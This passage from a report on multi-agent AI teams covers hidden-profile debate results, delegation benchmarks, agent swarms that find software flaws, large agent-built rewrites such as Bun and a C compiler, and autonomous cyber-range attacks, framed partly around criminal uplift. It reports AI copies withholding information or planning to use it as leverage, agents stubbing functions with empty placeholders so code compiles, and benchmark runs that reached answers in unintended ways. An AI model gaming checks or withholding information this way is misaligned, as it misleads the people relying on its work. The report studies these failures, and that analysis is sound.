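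If every copy has the same information, a debate can help them process it but can't add to it. Discussion is more useful when each copy has read different material, such as when a harness splits a large set of documents among them. Psychologists study this situation in human groups using "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice and the facts that only one member knows favour the right one.

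*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that one town is across a bridge, that another is beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the footpaths up a hill. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two have the facts that rule out the tunnel. The agents can work out that the hill is the right choice only by combining what they know.

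Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents could use the decisive facts once someone had stated them, but they rarely asked what the others knew and agreed too early, based on the facts they all shared. Larger groups did worse. People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Simple rules for how the agents communicate improved the results substantially, so a better harness can fix part of the problem.

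Anthropic's more recent test suggests that better models can fix part of the problem too. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job, in 400 trials per model. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, picked the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models picked it in 17–36% of trials, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so when the material fits into one context, even the best group in the test did worse than one agent.

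### Different models and outside checks

A team can also mix models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more errors than unrelated ones. But models from different developers still share many errors, and more accurate models share more. In the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found that their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

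Debate between different models has had mixed results. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups of small models mostly scored between the best and the worst single-model groups. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues had pairs of different models cooperate to find errors, instead of competing to win or trying to reach a consensus. This method consistently beat earlier forms of debate.

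A checker makes the largest difference. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple formula for why. Suppose that in each round a wrong copy switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right copy switches to a wrong one with probability b. If these chances stay constant, the copies' average accuracy moves toward

a / (a + b).

With a = 30% and b = 10%, this is 75%, so debate improves a group that starts at 60% accuracy and worsens one that starts at 85%. A checker that stops copies from abandoning correct answers brings b close to zero, and accuracy then climbs toward 100%. Choi and colleagues simulated a perfect checker by using the answer key to lock in every correct answer as soon as a copy gave it. After five rounds, the Qwen copies averaged 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary debate and 77% for voting, although a perfect checker would also help copies that never talk to each other.

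For a team without expertise, debate is a poor replacement for such a check. If a novice puts a technical question to ten copies, the copies will probably agree, whether the model usually gets such questions right or usually makes the same mistake. A debate will then supply arguments for their answer, and the novice can't tell whether it is right. An expert could notice a bad step and overrule the copies, so the same setup is likely to be more useful to someone who already has some of the judgement it is supposed to provide.

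## Experiments on delegation and team size

Delegation gives each agent its own part of a task, whereas in a debate all the copies work on the same question. A team that delegates can therefore cover more material than one agent in the same time. Experiments since 2025 have found anything from large gains to large losses, depending on the task, the model and how many tokens the team could use.

### A research system with subagents

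Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early multi-agent system for answering questions that require searching many sources. An orchestrator plans the research and typically starts three to five subagents at a time, each of which runs its own searches.

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team split the task among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed. Working in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

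Multi-agent teams typically used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, though (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times). Anthropic also analysed a separate test, BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find on the web, and found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams help mainly because they can use enough tokens on a hard question.

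These results don't settle whether the coordination or the spending did the work. Let P₁(b) be a single agent's score with a budget of b tokens, and Pₙ(B) the score of a team of n agents with a larger budget B. The team's lead is then

Pₙ(B) − P₁(b) = [P₁(B) − P₁(b)] + [Pₙ(B) − P₁(B)].

The first bracket is what a single agent would gain from the extra tokens, and the second is what coordination adds when the single agent and the team have the same token budget. The 90.2% figure combines the two gains. The 80% figure can't be used to separate them, because it comes from a different test and shows only that performance and token use were correlated.

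A single agent may also be unable to use the larger budget well, because its context fills up. Each subagent starts with an empty context, so a harness can be useful simply as a way to use more tokens on one problem. But Anthropic found a larger gain from moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

Making the subagents work together took a lot of engineering. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. When the orchestrator gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic had to teach the orchestrator to give each subagent a clear goal and boundaries. The company also warned that most programming tasks were poorly suited to multiple agents, because they had fewer parts that could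 run in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

### One agent and a team on the same budget

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, set out to measure the second bracket. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement of agents and a benchmark. Using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they compared a single agent with four kinds of team, keeping the prompts, tools and total budget the same.

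The table shows how the two simplest kinds of team did on the six benchmarks. The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise of 81% from 34.9% means a score of 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's score | Independent copies | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
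| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%. Peer agents that debated did somewhat better than an orchestrated team on web searches (+9%) and office tasks (+6%), but their performance on planning also fell sharply.

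The records of individual runs show why the results for finance and planning differed so much. To analyse a merger, one agent could read the news and regulatory decisions, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. Each could start without the others' results, and an orchestrator could combine their findings. A single agent working through the same material one search at a time didn't examine any of it in enough depth.

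In the planning test, a single agent could make an object in three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. The team spent its tokens on messages about a task that couldn't be usefully divided.

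Coordination also left agents fewer tokens to reason with on each turn. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, an orchestrated team 27.7, and a hybrid team, whose subagents could also write to each other, 44.3. The average budget of 4,800 tokens per task, divided evenly, gives about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent, 170 for the orchestrated team and 110 for the hybrid team.

### When a single agent is already good enough

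Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict when a team would help. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is how far the single agent's success rate lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect falls to zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, a team tends to do worse than one agent, because there is little left to gain and the cost of coordination stays the same.

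The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases on the two benchmarks for bug fixing and command-line work. The 45% figure is still rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below the estimate. The office tasks are an exception, since debating peers gained 6% even though single agents already completed 63%. In the version published in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle.

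If the rule holds even approximately, better models make teams unnecessary for tasks that used to need them. The single agents in the study fixed 52% of the bugs on average. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 solved about 95% of the full set of bugs that Kim and colleagues had sampled from, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A team could improve on that by at most about five percentage points.

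### How errors spread in a team

Kim and colleagues found that independent copies amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 compared with a single agent, while teams with an orchestrator amplified them by a factor of 4.4. They attribute the difference to checking. An orchestrator reads the subagents' work before using it, whereas the harness for independent copies joined the outputs without checking them.

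These figures, including the factor of 17 for independent copies, estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the records of each run. Failure rates differed far less. On average, single agents failed 53% of tasks, orchestrated teams 54%, and independent copies 63%, which is about 1.2 times the rate for single agents.

Central checking helped most with information that a subagent had left out or forgotten. Such omissions appeared in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator and 24.1% with independent copies. It helped less with arithmetic that drifted from the right value, which appeared in 18.3% and 23.2% of cases respectively. For a team of criminals, central checking matters mainly when the agents' outputs have to fit together, and much less when the agents can work separately, as in theft from many victims.

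### How far the results carry over

The statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on configurations that Kim and colleagues held back to test it. It is better at ranking the arrangements, and it picked the best one in 87% of those configurations. It is therefore more useful for deciding how to arrange agents on a familiar kind of task than for forecasting how well they will do. Two of the benchmarks also had only 20 tasks per configuration, so each of their results is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

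The newest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025 and old by the standards of late 2026. The token budgets were also small. A team sharing 4,800 tokens can't exchange many messages, while a criminal with $1,000 can buy hundreds of millions of tokens. A larger budget probably wouldn't remove the losses on tasks like the Minecraft planning, because that work can't be divided among agents. But some of the losses on other tasks may have come from the small budget, and a team with more tokens might avoid them.

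### Searching for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic tested teams with far larger budgets on finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. This task suits a team well because agents can search different parts of the code separately and check whether the flaws others report are real. Developers need to find these flaws to fix them, but attackers can use the same skill.

Anthropic compared two ways of using AI agents to find flaws in code. In the first, agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code. In the second, 45 agents received identical instructions and shared a forum, and each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). They chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent then judged whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

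| Set-up with Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| 45 coordinating agents | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |

The coordinating agents found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, using about four times as many tokens. But about half of those flaws were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Counting only flaws in the core directories, the coordinating agents found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in yield. Most of the coordinating agents' lead therefore came from a larger budget and a wider search area. Independent agents with the same budget and search area might have found nearly as many flaws.

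Still, the agents chose that wider area without a person planning the search. They built their own tools, specialised in different types of flaw, and were still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate late in the run. A small team might therefore not need an expert to divide up the work. Anthropic expects this kind of specialisation to outperform uncoordinated search in the future, although its experiment doesn't yet show a clear advantage per token.

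The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents had found, despite its much larger budget. An attacker or defender who wants to find as many flaws as possible would therefore do better to use both methods.

The choice of model also mattered a lot. The coordinating agents found 266 flaws with Mythos Preview and 41 with Claude Opus 4.8. That gap is larger than any difference in the experiment that can be attributed to coordination. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much damage a team could do with them.

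### Building one program together

The agents that searched for flaws didn't depend on each other's work, so if one missed a flaw, the others could carry on. Building a large piece of software is closer to a chained goal, because programmers have to make their parts fit together while all the parts keep changing.

Anthropic had each swarm of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each swarm had 12 hours, a shared forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tried five models and three ways of organising the swarms. Some swarms formed their own teams, some received a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned the work.

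Agents propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them into the main version. Anthropic recorded what share of pull requests the swarm merged and how much the agents worked on files that other agents had also written. A swarm can have a high merge rate because its agents never touch each other's files, so the two measures have to be read together.

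| Model | Merged its changes | Shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | few, especially in large swarms | little |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | most | little |
| Sonnet 5 | most | more |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm 980, but they closed few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts because each agent kept mostly to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, shared files widely and still merged most of its changes.

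The way Anthropic organised the swarms made little difference. Having a chief executive did not make up for poor coordination among a model's agents. This suggests that a small team can't easily fix a model's weakness in cooperation by writing better instructions, at least in a large project.

All the games were bad, including Sonnet 5's. They ran at a speed unsuitable for people, had confusing interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributed this to the models' poor taste and concluded that they still needed a lot of human direction. Agents can therefore merge code without making a good product. These agents had no test for whether a game was fun. A program that has to pass a fixed set of tests would be easier for them to build, because they could tell when they had succeeded.

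*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. This is consistent with the losses Kim and colleagues found on bug fixing, but the results with Sonnet 5 suggest that at least part of the problem is specific to particular models.

### Agents that keep information to themselves

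Some failures of teamwork are unrelated to the difficulty of the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents would help each other when they had nothing to lose by it. Ten copies of one model played 20 rounds of a simple game. Each copy had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, which other copies usually held. A public directory showed which copy had each piece. The copies could request and send information without limit or penalty, and their instructions were to maximise the whole group's revenue.

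The best policy was to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task once it was complete. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that and groups of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, although the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, general ability hardly predicted how well a group did.

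To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of each exchange. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the ideal result, so it understood how to do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, the group reached only 15%, because the copies were withholding information. In 39% of its private reasoning, o3 planned to hold information back or use it as leverage in bargaining, though it had no reason to under the rules.

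Fixes were fairly simple. A small payment for each piece of information sent almost tripled o3's output, to about half the ideal. Spelling out the best policy for GPT-5-mini doubled its output. A harness could also share all information automatically, as happened in the experiment when software answered the requests. This works when the harness's designer knows in advance what the agents need to share. In an open-ended project, the agents have to judge what would be useful to others, and a reluctant or careless model could still reduce the team's output.

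This test used models from 2025, and the game left out most of what makes cooperation hard. It mainly shows that a more capable model is not automatically a better team member. The software-building test suggests the same, since Mythos Preview found many flaws but its agents rarely worked on the same files.

### How large a team should be

Kim and colleagues varied the size of a team from one agent to nine. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating peers peaked earlier, and an orchestrated team gained little beyond five. Over the whole study, the number of turns T grew with the number of agents n roughly as

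T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 157 turns for ten agents and 500 for twenty, so doubling the team would roughly triple the turns needed. A team of twenty is much larger than any that Kim and colleagues tested. These estimates also apply to agents working together on one small task, not to a search that each agent can do alone.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of up to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The total number of tokens kept rising with team size. The number per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which Wu and colleagues call the efficient size. But eight agents still used more tokens in total than one, and this part of the experiment did not measure the quality of the results, so it can't show that eight is the best size for getting work done.

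In a second experiment, the researchers gave agents specialised roles under one coordinator and compared this team with two existing systems. The team completed 84% of the required functions, against 51% for MetaGPT, another multi-agent system, but used four times as many tokens. In the comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, token use was about equal. The team completed 86% of the functions and Claude Code 82%, but the team took a third longer. With only five applications, the four-point difference is weak evidence of any gain.

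The copies' tendency to make the same choices also wastes effort in larger teams. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, although they could talk to each other. In another experiment, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. A forum or a fixed rule for taking turns can prevent some of this waste. Without a forum or rule like this, a thousand copies may do much less than a thousand times the work of a single copy.

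### Newer models and harder tasks

Recent models still do better on web searches as a team, even when a single agent does very well. The table compares BrowseComp scores from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each model. Anthropic corrected the scores for Opus 4.6 after finding that some runs had reached answers in unintended ways.

| Model | Single agent | Multi-agent system | Reduction in failures |
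|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

All three single agents scored far above Kim and colleagues' threshold of 45%, yet the benefit of a team grew from one model to the next. The results don't necessarily contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed, while Anthropic emphasised that teams of Mythos 5 gave better results for a given waiting time. A team can save time by using more tokens at once. Anthropic may also have improved the harness between models, so the table can't show how much of the growth came from the models themselves.

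For someone with money to spend, the comparison at a given waiting time may be more relevant. It suggests that the threshold is a poor guide to what a well-funded team can achieve on tasks that divide easily. On tasks that don't divide, a better model is likely to help more than a larger team. The tasks that depend on a harness also change over time. Once a single agent can finish a job reliably, extra agents can only make it faster, and the harness then matters more for larger jobs that a single agent still can't finish.

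Developers have begun to train models to direct other agents. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "puppeteer" that learns which agent should act next as a task develops, instead of following a fixed plan. According to Anthropic's statements in the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, its Opus 5 model, released in July 2026, is better than earlier models at delegating to subagents without being told to. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, has also trained a model to direct swarms of agents.

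A good orchestrator can't fully make up for weak subagents, though. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in orchestrated teams, those with strong subagents did better than those with a strong orchestrator. They tested only web searches, but the result suggests that a small group of people can't expect one excellent model directing many weaker ones to do as well as a system with strong subagents.

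Training of this kind lowers the skill a user needs. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers had to work out by trial and error how an orchestrator should divide a question. If the model has learned to do this, a user who has never built a harness gets much of the benefit from the start. If the model is also open-weight, those users include people whom no developer can monitor or cut off.

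## Large projects finished by one person or a few with many agents

In 2026, several programmers and researchers used AI agents for work that would normally take a team months or years, and published the costs. The projects were lawful, but they show how much one person or a few people can do with many copies when the budget is far larger than in most controlled experiments.

### A compiler written from scratch

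A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can carry out. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C language. He wanted it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents worked for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and without internet access, and the project cost just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites and built a working Linux kernel for three families of processor.

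The harness had no orchestrator, so each agent chose its next task and marked it as taken. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could fix a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was in effect one giant test. All 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so the extra agents added nothing.

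Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, a long-established C compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled something in the selected files. Each agent could therefore look for a different bug, so they could do much of the work in parallel instead of one step at a time. But the test required an existing compiler that could already compile the kernel, and a person who saw how to use it.

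The compiler was far from a replacement for GCC. It still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, had bugs. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits.

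Carlini had given the same project to each earlier Claude 4 model, and the results had improved quickly. Models before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Carlini does not report whether those attempts used as many agents, so we can't tell how much of the progress came from the harness.

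Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the agents' code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that translating and rewriting software are becoming tasks for AI, while good design still depends on human judgement.

### Hundreds of agents on one browser

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried a much larger group of agents in January 2026. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in close to a week. According to Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases*, the company had first given the browser to a single agent, which failed because the task was too much for it.

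Cursor's first attempt at using a group of agents also failed. All the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, which only one of them could change at a time. Some held the file for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then changed the system so that agents no longer had to wait for the file, but they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

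A hierarchy solved most of this. Planner agents studied the code and created tasks, and worker agents completed them without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could then change the same code with few conflicts. The system still needed periodic fresh starts, because agents drifted from their task or ran for far too long. Lin thinks the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the harness or the model, and getting it right took the company a lot of experimentation. In Anthropic's later software-building test, a chief executive agent made little difference, so the value of a hierarchy may depend on the model and the size of the group.

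Lin doesn't give a dollar cost but reports that the agents used trillions of tokens. At the average price Carlini paid, one trillion tokens would cost about $9 million. Even a quarter of that would be more than twice the budget of an OC3 criminal syndicate on RAND's scale. Few people could pay for hundreds of agents at this rate, even though one person may be able to direct that many.

The quality of the browser is hard to judge because Lin reports its size but not how many tests it passed. A second project better shows how much work such a run leaves for people. Agents spent more than three weeks replacing one of the main building blocks of Cursor's product, adding 266,000 lines of code and deleting 193,000. The new code passed the company's automated tests, but people still had to review it carefully before Cursor could use it.

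### Translating Bun

Agents have had their clearest successes in translating existing programs from one programming language to another. Bun is a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in the Zig language, and by 2026 Bun had grown to 535,496 lines. It also had memory errors that caused crashes. The Rust language rules out many such errors before a program can run.

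*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated all of Bun into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 copies ran at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a model the company had not yet released, so few outsiders could have repeated the project at the time.

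Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's typical Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other copies. After a trial on three files, the harness worked through all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

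At first, none of the code worked. The Rust compiler eventually listed about 16,000 errors, and the harness divided them among the copies. Once the program ran, the copies turned to Bun's existing test suite, which could check the translation because its tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version when the entire suite of about 60,000 tests passed on every operating system.

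The project needed little human labour, but it did need close supervision from Sumner, the person who knew the program best. Two minutes into the full run, some of the copies began to undo each other's work. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner spotted both problems and changed the instructions. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the copies' output and corrected the process that produced it.

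Sumner counts 19 bugs that the translation introduced and the tests missed, mostly where similar-looking code means different things in the two languages. The Bun team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code has run on it since June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

### Translating GitHub's agent software

In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Stephen Toub describes how GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, moved the program that runs its Copilot agents to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks and about $120,000 in tokens. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two (quoted in Downie, *Making the migration affordable*, 2026).

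GitHub replaced the program piece by piece in 128 sets of changes, running its existing tests on the new code throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that new releases continued in the meantime. For one part of the program, Toub ran 15 agent sessions in parallel, each on its own version of the code. In GitHub's own measurements, the Rust program ran three to six times as fast as the old one in its standard set-up.

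GitHub's publicity credited the project to "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), the software engineer Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense. Toub led the project and agents wrote most of the code, but colleagues connected the new program to GitHub's other software and reviewed the changes. Jovanović adds that nobody read all 800,000 lines, so GitHub's confidence in the result rests largely on tests.

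Rewrites of large programs used to have a poor record. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years, because developers keep adding features to the old program and then have to add them to the new one. A faster rewrite avoids much of this extra work. Bun's took 11 days, too little time for the old program to change much, so running many copies in parallel probably saved labour as well as time.

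### The attack on HAWK

HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure key strength in bits, so halving it cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage to find the attack. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, before anyone had put it to use.

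The time and cost of the HAWK work suggest that many copies took part, but don't establish it on their own. The work cost almost $1,700 an hour. If all 64 of Bun's copies had run throughout the 11 days, each would have cost about $10 an hour, and at that rate the HAWK budget would have paid for about 170 copies at once. Mythos Preview may have cost more per token or used more tokens, which would make the number smaller. HAWK is therefore strong evidence of what one researcher can achieve with a leading model, but much weaker evidence about the benefit of many copies.

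It also differs from the translations because the model had to discover something that experts had missed. Still, the scheme was public and precisely defined, and cryptographers can tell whether a claimed attack is real by checking the mathematics or running the attack on a small version of a scheme.

### Why the checker mattered

The table compares what the agents in the four software projects had to work from.

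| Project | Agents at once | AI cost | Existing model for the work | How agents' work was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | $20,000 | the C language and GCC | public test suites, then comparison with GCC |
| Cursor's browser | hundreds | unpublished | the public standards for web pages | a judge agent; Lin reports no test scores |
| Bun | up to 64 | $165,000 | the Zig version | about 60,000 existing tests |
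| GitHub's agent software | 15 on one part | $120,000 | the old version | existing tests, human review |

The compiler, Bun and GitHub's software all had automatic tests that came from outside the agents' own work. Such tests let a harness use many copies without a person reading everything they write, because each copy can check whether its change worked. But Carlini warns that the agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are not nearly perfect. Bun's empty placeholders, for example, compiled without doing any of the work. Carlini spent more effort on the tests and other feedback than on anything else.

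Agents can use a checker to find out that they have failed, but this is not enough if the model lacks the ability to fix the problem. The speed of a compiled program is easy to measure, and Carlini made one agent responsible for improving it, but the results stayed poor.

Extra copies have accomplished much less where agents have no good way to test their work. The swarms in Anthropic's software-building test, for instance, produced only bad games. The software company Teleport spent three months, with 13 engineers, using AI to look for security flaws in its own code. Some agents examined each part of the code while others challenged, judged and summarised the findings. According to an advertisement in Osmani's *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026), this system did worse than a person who opened one file and typed a plain prompt. An advertisement is weak evidence, but the result fits the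 experiments on debate, in which copies were poor judges of each other's answers.

In the successful projects, failed attempts also did little harm. The copies working on Bun could produce 16,000 errors and hundreds of failed tests, then try again. An attacker who searches downloaded software for flaws has the same freedom, but an intruder in a live network or a novice in a laboratory does not. The intruder and the novice also cannot download a test suite that shows whether their plan would work.

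### What experts contributed

In each software project, people with unusual knowledge prepared the work. Carlini found the compiler tests and devised the comparison with GCC. Sumner had written the original Bun and could recognise a bad translation. Toub had colleagues who knew GitHub's software. All of them could tell when the agents reported progress but were doing the wrong thing.

Some of this preparation is turning into ready-made software. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that studies an old program, proposes a plan for rewriting it and waits for the user's approval. It then runs the old and new versions on identical inputs and compares the results. It also inserts deliberate faults to check that its tests catch them. A user who could not have designed such tests can now get them from a tool. But the add-on relies on the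 old program to define the right answer, so it is much less useful to someone attempting something new.

### How far the evidence goes

These reports probably give too favourable a picture. People rarely report spending $100,000 on agents that produced nothing, and Anthropic, Cursor and GitHub all sell the kind of tool they were describing. Large rewrites are no longer rare, though. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord among the other companies that have recently begun or finished one, but a list of companies that went ahead can't show how often such projects fail.

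The estimates of human labour are also uncertain, because no human team did the same work. If Sumner is right about Bun, one engineer did work in 11 days that would otherwise have taken three person-years. That is more than half of the roughly five person-years in an OC3 operation, and it cost less than a fifth of such an operation's maximum budget. It is still far less labour than an OC4 operation involves, and all of it was programming.

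No one ran any of these projects with a single agent on the same budget. Cursor's failed attempt with one agent comes closest, but when the company moved to a group, it changed its whole way of working as well as the number of agents. The copies' main contribution seems to have been speed. Sixteen agents worked on the compiler for two weeks, or 224 days of work for one agent, and 64 copies worked on Bun for 11 days, or 704 days. If a single agent could have kept up the same pace without losing track, it would have needed more than seven months for the compiler and almost two years for Bun.

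Saving that much time can decide whether a project happens. Sumner would not have started a translation that took a year, and a criminal may have only weeks before defenders fix a weakness. The uplift in these projects was therefore large for experts, whether it came mostly from the model or from the number of copies. The projects don't measure what a beginner would have achieved with the same agents and money.

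## Tests of dangerous capability and trials with novices

Experts with lawful aims carried out the large projects in software and cryptography. Researchers have also tested how far AI can get with a harmful task. In some tests, the AI attacks a simulated target without human help. In others, researchers compare what a group of people achieves with AI to what a similar group achieves without it.

### Simulated company networks

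The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. An AI agent has to attack the whole network without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The range tests a chained goal. The institute scores each attempt by how many steps the agent completes within 100 million tokens. This is more informative than a pass or fail, which would not distinguish an agent that stops at step 3 from one that stops at step 30.

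In tests from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model did better. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. The table gives the main results of 2026, including those for Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range.

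| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none (16 of 32 steps on average) |
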